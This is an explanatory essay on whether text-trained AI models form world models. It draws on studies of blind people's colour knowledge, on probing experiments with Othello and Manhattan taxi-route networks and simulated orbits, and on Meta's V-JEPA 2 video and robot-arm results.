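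The roboticist Sergey Levine credits LLMs with more than Browning and LeCun do, but is more cautious than Sutskever. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) thinks language models succeed because text lets them copy the results of human thought. People learned from the world and wrote down their conclusions, and the models learn from those. He contrasts this with the idea that the mind may work in a similar way to a language model. The appeal of that idea is that training a language model is simple and produces something with many of the mind's abilities, and we accept Hooke's law of springs partly because it is simple and predicts so well.

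*The cave allegory revisited* takes its title from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. It describes GPT as even worse off than the prisoners, like a blind oracle in a deeper cave who only hears them talking about the shadows. On this account, GPT still learns a remarkable amount.

On Levine's explanation, a language model can be very good at anything people have thought through and written about, and should struggle where nobody has done the thinking for it. The conclusions it copies can be detailed and correct, but his view suggests that such models lack the ability to learn from the world as people do. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, Sutskever rejected the common inference that a system that learns to imitate people can't surpass them, though he agreed that it looks that way on the surface.

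A conclusion that a system has copied usually looks the same as one it has worked out for itself. One way to tell them apart is to ask about something that nobody has described. Psychologists have done this with people born blind, who can learn about colour only from what others say.

### What people born blind know about colour and animals

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could help a blind person understand colour. He suggested that someone who was told marigolds were yellow might repeat the fact but believe yellow was a texture. But in 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who understood that colours belong to physical objects and that people perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

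One child can't settle the matter, and may simply have memorised the colour of milk. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked harder questions of 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. They also compared both groups with more sighted people online. The participants received animals' names on cards, in Braille or print. They ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also picked the odd one out by shape from sets of three, and chose whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

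The two groups knew many of the same things. Their average rankings by size and height were nearly identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants judged that elephants are bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted participants. But individual blind participants were less accurate. Their size rankings agreed with the online group's about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the sighted participants. Only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

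The sorting tasks gave the most informative result. Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions. If they do, they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. To measure ease of description, the researchers asked the sighted participants to label their piles and scored how brief and consistent the labels were.

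| Animals sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (correlation) | How easily sighted people described the piles (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The groups agreed least about colour, although it was by far the easiest feature to put into words. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people relied on remembered descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that the blind participants were mostly inferring an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not the colour of its breast.

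The participants' mistakes point to the same explanation. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, and 45 per cent thought that rhinos do, which is a reasonable guess about a land mammal. When asked to pick the odd one out among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of the sighted chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of the blind chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks are fish, and they have scales that are too fine to see easily. Of the blind participants, 55 per cent said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted.

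This is evidence that language conveys a good deal in traces, and that people leave facts unstated even when they are very easy to put into words. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, responded that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the gap may have more to do with what people choose to mention than with what language can express.

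In a second experiment, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues looked for a deeper kind of knowledge (*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, 2021). According to Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society, they asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars.

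The researchers then invented objects that nobody could have heard about. The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* quotes descriptions of "a green gem that is spiky" and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. When asked whether another object of the same kind would be the same colour, blind and sighted people gave the same answers. The blind participants could not have copied these answers from anyone, so they must have had some general understanding of how an object's colour depends on what it is and what it is for.

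Yet in the same line of research, only about half of the blind participants labelled bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. A model that has read far more than any person does better on such facts. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, whereas some smaller models call bananas green, apparently because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. GPT-4's answers fit Sutskever's idea of an exchange rate, since a system that reads enough can still learn facts that people rarely state.

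Language also seems to pass on some loose associations. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early in life think so too, though less strongly.

### Touch, movement and hearing

The obvious objection to using blind people as a model for LLMs is that blind people learn from more than text. They pick up cups, bump into tables and hear things break. They have felt round and square objects, so "round" means more to them than its connections with other words. Locke made a similar point when he argued that a blind person could learn the shape of a new statue from a description, but not its colour.

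*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* uses the term "remappable" for properties such as size and shape, which sighted people usually learn by looking but others can learn by touch. This may partly explain why the blind and sighted groups agreed much more about animals' shapes than about their colours, although most people have felt a dog but not a rhino. A later experiment, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, found that blind people used fewer gestures than sighted people to represent animals and objects too large to handle, but about as many for objects they could handle.

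Blind people's knowledge of colour is the fairest comparison with a text-only model, because colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing, but the evidence is mixed. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an older study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups. Even blind people's understanding of colour relies on ideas about objects, causes and other people's purposes, some of which may have come from handling things. The studies therefore show that people can understand a great deal about the visible world without vision, but they can't show that words alone would be enough.

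Children born blind are a problem for LeCun's byte count, which includes only the optic nerves. By that measure, such a child may receive no data at all, yet grows up knowing how cups behave. LeCun's essay with Browning suggests a possible answer. They attribute deep understanding to watching the world, "exploring it, experimenting in it" and interacting with other people, and only watching requires sight. This reply would be reasonable, but LeCun could then no longer use the amount of visual data to explain what a child knows.

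Hauptman and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by giving the same task to people and to a model with no senses. They asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colours served one object's purpose but were irrelevant or distracting for the other.

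Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of the sighted, compared with 0.72 among the sighted themselves. All the groups gave more colours to objects that benefited from them. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that "colors grab a kid's attention". GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of each human group. (Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, although GPT-4 could accept images when OpenAI announced it.)

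When the researchers looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.6) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). This would be expected if GPT-4 and the blind participants had both learned about colour from language, while the sighted participants were partly remembering what they had seen. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what an object is for, as people seem to, or imitates such reasoning using its enormous memory for text. Some of its answers were unlike a person's. For example, it gave scrapbooking tape far more colours than its average object, while sighted people gave it slightly fewer than their average.

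## What text-only models have learned about the physical world

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun made a testable prediction about text. If someone pushes a table, everyone knows that an object sitting on it will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it. His reason was that text holds a tiny amount of information about the world compared with what we need to know.

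By 2023, chatbots were answering the question correctly.

The claim that no text explains it was doubtful from the start. Physics textbooks often include an exercise about a crate on the back of a lorry that is pulling away. The crate moves with the lorry as long as friction can accelerate it just as fast:

$$a\le\mu_s g$$

Here $a$ is the lorry's acceleration, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu_s$ measures how well the two surfaces grip. If $\mu_s$ is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared. The same rule applies to a phone on a table. The textbook therefore covers both LeCun's example and an exception he didn't mention, which is that the phone slips if the table is shoved hard enough.

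The transcript of LeCun's interview, which explains his example, is now on the web, so a newer model may have read the answer there. Even a memorised answer counts against the claim that the information isn't in any text, but it would mean little if the model had found it only in LeCun's own words.

Changing the story makes a better test. When the table moves, a marble on it will lag behind, and a lamp hanging from the ceiling just above the table won't move at all. A model that consistently gets such variations right is doing what a world model in the broad sense requires.

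LeCun compared learning from text to Cyc, a project that has spent decades writing down common-sense facts by hand, and called the approach basically hopeless. But a language model doesn't need such a list if it can infer the facts from passing remarks, such as mentions of spilled coffee.

### Reading a network's internal activity

A model can give the right answer for a poor reason, so researchers also look for knowledge inside the network. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one fact from that list. The simplest kind is linear:

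$$\hat{y}=Wh+b$$

The list of numbers is $h$, the probe learns $W$ and $b$, and $\hat{y}$ is its output. To test whether a network tracks a cup's position, researchers could give it a thousand stories in which the cup ends up in different places. They would fit $W$ and $b$ to most of the stories and test the probe on the rest. If the probe correctly predicts the cup's position in those remaining stories, $h$ must contain that position in some form.

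Probe results need to be compared with those from an untrained network, because even an untrained network preserves some information about its input. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions from taxi rides and used a probe to find the taxi's current intersection. The probe was right 10 per cent of the time with an untrained network and 91 to 99 per cent of the time with the trained ones, so training had made the position far easier to read.

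The best-known early result of this kind came from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. The lists gave the squares in order of play but not the colour of the disc on each, yet probes could recover the board from the network's internal activity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that describing discs as the current player's or the opponent's gives different results from describing them as black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the fact in the wrong form, even though the network represents it.

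In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2, a language model from Meta trained on ordinary text rather than games. They gave it the names of places and events and found that linear probes could recover the places' locations and the events' dates. The result shows that a model can arrange scattered facts into something like a map and a calendar. But this is a much easier case than the pushed table, because text is full of coordinates, dates and remarks about which towns are close together. The task also doesn't require the model to predict what will happen to anything.

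A more basic limit of probes is that they can detect information that the network never uses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out that if a probe can read several different descriptions of the world from the same network activity, probing can't show which one the network relies on.

To find out whether a network uses a fact that part of its activity seems to represent, researchers have to change that activity and check whether the output changes to match. When Li and colleagues changed how Othello-GPT internally represented the state of a square, the moves it predicted changed to fit the altered board.

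This is good evidence that the network uses its board, but the board may be unreliable. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis by jylin04 and others that concluded Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, instead of one coherent model. Narrow rules can still add up to a world model in the broad sense, but they are more likely to fail in positions that were rare in training.

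### Ratings of the senses and the body

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested what models know about qualities that Othello lacks, such as smell and texture, by comparing human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Some of the human ratings came from the Glasgow Norms, a survey in which 829 people rated words for qualities such as how emotional they are or how easy they are to picture. Others came from a survey in which people rated how strongly they experience something through each sense and how much they use parts of the body, such as the hands or feet. According to PolyU, the Hong Kong university whose researchers led the study, the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

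The models' answers matched people's well for qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well for sensory qualities, and least well for qualities related to movement.

Missing information could plausibly explain this, which makes it some of the better evidence for LeCun's argument. Writers often mention that a funeral is sad, but they have little reason to mention how much a person uses their feet when climbing a ladder.

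However, the task measures how closely a model's ratings match those of people reporting their own experience. A model could underrate the role of feet in climbing a ladder and still predict correctly that someone who steps on a broken rung will fall. Similarly, people born blind differ from sighted people in some of what they know about appearances, but they understand a great deal about the visible world. Xu and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence about how text-trained models represent bodily experience than about whether they can predict physical events.

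*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, examines what a model learns about vision from text before it has seen any pictures. To build a model that accepts images, companies often train a language model on text, connect it to a network that processes images, and then train the combination on examples that include pictures. The researchers studied all these stages in over 100 controlled experiments, with five sizes of model and many mixtures of text, using 500,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

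Researchers have found that training on text prepares a model for vision in two separable ways. It helps the model perceive images and reason about what it sees. The reasoning ability came mostly from computer code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept growing as the models trained on more of this text. Code's contribution is surprising because code hardly ever describes how things look. But code contains a lot of structure, and the skill of following structure seems to carry over to pictures.

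The models had already been trained on images when the researchers tested their vision. The experiments therefore show that text can prepare a model to learn from images, but not that text can replace them.

### A street map from taxi directions

Some of the strongest evidence against text-trained world models comes from experiments that contain no English. Vafa and colleagues chose the streets of Manhattan as a world in which they knew every correct answer. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They used records of taxi rides to write routes as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north, north-west and east. They then trained networks from scratch to predict the next direction.

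There were three kinds of training route: 2.9 million shortest routes between two points, 31 million shortest routes on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks.

The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

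But the next turn is easy to get right. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a player who knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal in one but not in the other.

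The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, whatever is legal after one must be legal after the other. Their compression score measures how well a network respects this. If two routes lead to different places, some sequence of turns will be legal after only one of them, and the distinction scores measure how well a network finds such sequences. One of these, recall, is

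$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap(A_1\setminus A_2)|}{|B|}$$

Here $B$ contains the shortest sequences of turns that are legal after the first route but not the second, and $A_1\setminus A_2$ contains the sequences that the network accepts after the first route but not the second. The network accepts a sequence if it gives every turn in it a probability above one per cent.

| Trained on | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
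|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The networks were also fragile. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. The network trained on random walks was far more robust, and 74 per cent of its routes were still valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns at random.

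Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few random errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

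A shortage of data can't be the reason. To write the map down as a list, one needs a start, a direction and an end for each street:

$$9{,}846\times(12.2+3+12.2)\approx2.7\times10^{5}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 34 kilobytes, and the network had 1.5 billion parameters to store it in. It was trained on 4.7 billion tokens, or nearly half a million per street.

### Looking for the map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reinterpreted this result after examining the internals of the network trained on random walks and finding a largely accurate map.

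Each intersection had its own pattern of activity inside the network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the researchers could recognise the current intersection from these patterns with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the network used the patterns, they "teleported" the taxi by changing its recorded position to an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether the network predicted the turn from there to the destination. This worked in at least one case for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

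The model also represented the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers activated the pattern for one intersection and entered a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

The network also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the direction to the destination. When they disabled it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. An accurate map alone would therefore not have been enough for good navigation.

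The network's errors came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections as patterns in a small space, so the patterns overlap. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to stand out, but it weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger than it, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection but is illegal at the taxi's true position. When the researchers strengthened the true signal or removed the interference, the probability of an illegal turn fell sharply.

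Such situations were very rare in training, where rides typically started 9 moves from the destination. In the test behind the implied map, the typical distance was 32 moves. The network still reached the destination in 81 per cent of these rides and made an illegal turn in only 8.5 per cent.

Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression score. They checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had the correct position after both routes in every pair, including 94 that failed the test. The failures came from the difficulty of the long sequences that followed. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the routes the same, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

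By the broad definition, this network has a world model but uses it unreliably. Beckmann and colleagues studied only the random-walk network in this detail. Vafa and colleagues may still be right about the two networks trained on shortest routes, which scored much worse in the original tests. Critics of language models often conclude from a strange mistake that the model has no representation of the situation. The re-analysis weakens this kind of argument, because a network with a good representation can make the same mistake when it tracks its current state incorrectly.

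### Orbits without gravity

A network has to learn streets one at a time because they are arbitrary, but the laws of motion are compact, and a network that discovered them could use them in situations it had never seen. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would discover these laws. They wrote the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems as 20 billion tokens, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) above 0.9999.

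The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses, without knowing what caused them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers tested whether the network had learned only to describe orbits, as Kepler did, or had also learned the forces behind them, as Newton did. They gave it a little extra training on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

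They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. For one sample of systems, the formula was

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. A simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

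This comparison was a little unfair. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, and planets barely move their sun, so the orbits contain hardly any information about a planet's mass. Jupiter, for example, shifts our sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), a third of the smallest step the tokens could record. No learner could have worked out a planet's mass from such data, and the mass is needed to calculate the full force.

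But missing information doesn't explain the whole failure. For our solar system, the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses cancelled out, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, where each body visibly moves the other. In principle, the sizes of the two orbits and the time they take determine both masses. The network's predictions fitted a force proportional to $m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong.

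Vafa and colleagues mention one system, by Lemos and colleagues (2023), that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits. Its network had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to discover the law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up the original failure and attributes a guiding role to inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations when several fit the data. If one learner gets Newton's law from the same kind of data that gives another nonsense, the failure comes from the learner rather than the data.

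This experiment is awkward for both LeCun and his opponents. The network learned from exact measurements of moving bodies, which are much closer to the data he recommends than prose is, but it didn't discover the physics. He could fairly reply that it was predicting tokens, a method he rejects. A language model doesn't have to discover Newton's law, since it can learn the law from textbooks, but it may still fail to apply it.

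### The same facts, different learners

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues compared several network designs on an even simpler world, a walker on a line with five positions. At each step the walker moves left, moves right or stays put. Its current position depends only on how many steps it took each way, so the list of moves contains everything a learner needs.

The researchers trained the networks on lists of moves. To test what the networks had learned, they gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained a network on 100 labelled lists. A network that relies on the walker's position should give two lists the same label if they lead to the same position, and often different labels if they don't. The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of labels and did the same for Othello, with the board in place of the walker's position. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no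 better than an uninformative model.

| Network, after training on moves | Line: same position | Line: different positions | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The transformer, the design behind most language models, did worst on the line task. The other two designs pass a running summary from each step to the next, which suits this task. All three had the same data, so the gap must come from how they learn. In Othello, a transformer trained on moves scored no better than an untrained one, which got 0.71 and 0.84.

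The networks often treated two Othello boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves. Next-token training rewards this, because a network only has to predict which moves can come next. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar tendency in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. The tendency helped somewhat there, because if the network represented one intersection as another, its next turn was often legal anyway, and it could recover its position from its memory of the previous few steps.

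The choice of training examples matters too. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both did well on tests of legal moves and on probes. But when two openings led to the same board, the championship version usually failed to treat them as equivalent, while the other version did well on this test.

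The taxi networks followed the same pattern, learning the map better from random walks than from shortest routes. There were also more random walks, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The set of routes with altered distances was more than ten times as large as the set of plain shortest routes, yet training on it produced a slightly lower compression score.

Expert players and sensible drivers encounter only a small share of the situations that are possible in a game or on the road. Ordinary writing may have a similar bias, since writers leave out what their readers already know. If so, text has a weakness as training data that collecting more of the same text might do little to fix, though writing more varied text might help a great deal.

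### Language models that have read only text

The taxi and Othello networks were not trained on sentences, and the evidence from full language models is less clear-cut. Patel and Pavlick (2022), cited by Vafa and colleagues, found that larger language models could connect words such as "north" and "east" with positions on a grid, and apply them to grids with new layouts.

Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats, with statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". There are only six possible arrangements. Developers had released several of the models for anyone to download.

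| Model | Solved the puzzle | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110 billion) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, the models often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were allowed. The prompt contained all the information needed, so these were failures of reasoning. The results may overstate the problem, since in the taxi network a model could have a low compression score and still represent the right position. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor guides to what text-trained systems can do now.

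Testing the most capable models of 2026 wouldn't settle the matter either, because they also train on images. If one correctly predicts what a marble will do on a moving table, it may have learned this from pictures. It has also had reinforcement learning, which can teach it to use what it knows more carefully, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean it knows more about tables. A failure would be more informative, because if a model that has seen billions of images still can't predict what the marble will do, a lack of visual data is unlikely to be the main cause.

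A new model trained only on text would be a better test, but its developers would have to be strict about where the text came from. Developers now train many models partly on text written by other models. If those other models were trained on images, some of what they learned from the images could reach the new model through their text.

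## What models have learned from video

LeCun's fourth premise is that a system can learn what text leaves out by predicting video. He adds that it should predict an abstract description of what comes next rather than the pixels.

### Why predicted pixels blur

Suppose a pen balanced on someone's palm is equally likely to fall to the left or to the right. One pixel on the left will be black (1) if the pen falls that way and white (0) if it doesn't. If a network predicts the value $g$ for this pixel, its average squared error is

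$$\tfrac12(1-g)^2+\tfrac12 g^2$$

This is smallest at $g=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0.25. Predicting black or white gives an average error of 0.5, twice as much. The same is true of the pixels on the right, so the network minimizes its average error by drawing two half-grey pens, one on each side, even though that picture is certain to be wrong. The Next Web reports another of LeCun's examples, a camera that pans across a room. The network can't predict what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

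A language model avoids this blurring by assigning a probability to "left" and to "right" and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Most of today's video generators do something similar by turning random noise into one sharp, possible future, and different noise may produce a pen that falls the other way. Blurring is therefore a fault of one way of predicting pixels, not of all of them.

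LeCun's other complaint, that pixel prediction wastes effort, still applies to these generators. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a generator having to predict the position of every blade of grass in a field. Such details are the "unreliable bits" that LeCun warned about in the slide before his cake analogy.

### JEPA step by step

V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta, and LeCun is one of the paper's authors. It divides each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels by two frames and hides some of them. Training then repeats four steps.

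1. An encoder, $E_\theta$, turns the visible blocks $x$ into codes, which are long lists of numbers.
2. A second encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, receives the complete clip $y$ and produces codes for all the blocks, including the hidden ones.
3. A predictor, $P_\phi$, receives the codes from step 1, together with markers $\Delta_y$ that give the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the hidden blocks' codes.
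4. The training program adjusts the first encoder, the predictor and the markers to bring the predicted codes closer to those from step 2.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\left\lVert P_\phi\big(\Delta_y,E_\theta(x)\big)-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\right\rVert_1$$

The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual codes. It does this only for the hidden blocks.

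Like the Barlow Twins networks, these ones could get a perfect score by giving every input the same code, a failure that researchers call collapse. The "sg", short for stop-gradient, makes it harder to reach, because the program treats the second encoder's codes as fixed targets and can't adjust that encoder to make them easier to predict. Instead, the second encoder slowly follows the first:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta$$

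With $m=0.999$, for example, the second encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the first at each step. This makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) says that JEPA models are more robust than earlier approaches but can still collapse.

For a single frame of 256 by 256 pixels, V-JEPA 2's encoder produces a code of $16\times16\times1{,}408=360{,}448$ numbers, more than the frame's 196,608 colour values. The code is still abstract, because the encoder can leave out details. For example, a code can record that the pen will end up on the floor without recording the direction in which it falls.

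If the code does record the direction, the old problem comes back, because V-JEPA makes a single prediction and assigns no probabilities. *VJEPA* (2026), where the V stands for "variational", proposes a version that predicts a range of possible codes with a probability for each.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million videos and pictures, including more than a million hours of video. They froze the encoder for several tests so it couldn't learn from the test data.

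One test used 100 hours of first-person recordings of people cooking in 45 kitchens. V-JEPA 2 is given a clip that stops one second before an action begins and must pick the action from 3,568 possibilities, such as "wash sink". A small additional network, trained on labelled examples, turns the model's codes into action names. The correct action was among its first five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The best earlier system, PlausiVL, scored 27.6 per cent. PlausiVL is built on a language model and has 8 billion parameters, while V-JEPA 2's largest encoder has about 1 billion.

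This is good evidence that training on video helps a system anticipate everyday events. The system still missed three actions in five, and did worse when predicting further ahead. Some of the misses were reasonable, since someone standing at a sink may well turn on the tap before washing the sink.

### Moving a cup

Kitchen videos don't show how a robot arm responds to commands, so Assran and colleagues trained a second predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated remotely by people. Each clip came with a record of the gripper's position, from which the researchers calculated its movements. The predictor learned to predict the code for the next frame from the code for the current frame and the gripper's movement. This is almost exactly LeCun's definition of a world model, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$.

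To give the robot a task, the researchers show it a picture of the result they want. The system then looks for the movement $a$ that minimises

$$\left\lVert P(a;\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\right\rVert_1$$

Here $z_k$ is the code for the current camera image, $s_k$ is the gripper's position and $z_g$ is the code for the goal picture. The system tries 800 movements at random, keeps the best, tries another 800 close to those, and does this ten times. It makes the best movement, takes a new camera image and plans again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

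The researchers tested this system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million recorded robot movements, and the researchers trained it further on the collection that their own 62 hours came from. The table gives success rates across 20 attempts.

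| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The robot needed more help than the table shows. In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the result, so it didn't have to work out that it should grasp the cup first. The system also often couldn't see the robot's base and misjudged directions, so they tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well. Still, the robot moved real objects in rooms it had never seen, which no text-only model could do.

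### The language model's part

V-JEPA 2 can also answer questions about videos, but only with a language model attached, because its encoder produces numbers rather than words. Assran and colleagues trained a small connecting network to turn those numbers into input for Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the combination on 88.5 million pictures and videos paired with text. The combined system scored 84.0 per cent on PerceptionTest, a test of memory, physics and meaning in short videos. The previous best system of its size scored 82.7 per cent.

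To measure the encoder's contribution, the researchers attached different encoders to the same language model, Qwen2-7B, and trained each combination on the same 18 million examples. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 per cent over seven tests, compared with 49.1 for the best of three image encoders trained on captioned pictures. Its lead was largest on questions about the order and timing of events, where one would expect video to help most.

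The experiment shows that an encoder can learn useful things about motion without words. But the language model stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show how much of the physical reasoning came from the video and how much from Qwen2's training text.

### Sixty times a child's video

V-JEPA 2's training video lasts about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but the model sees fewer and coarser pictures per hour than a child does. It is still ahead when the comparison is in bytes. At four frames a second and 256 by 256 pixels, a million hours of video contains

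$$256\times256\times3\times4\times3.6\times10^9\approx2.8\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is about 25 times LeCun's later total for the child, although it is based on raw pixels and his is based on the signal after the retina has compressed it.

Assran and colleagues found that increasing the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million raised a network's average score on six recognition tests by one percentage point. Filtering one large collection of YouTube videos to train the network on more relevant scenes raised the average by 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase did.

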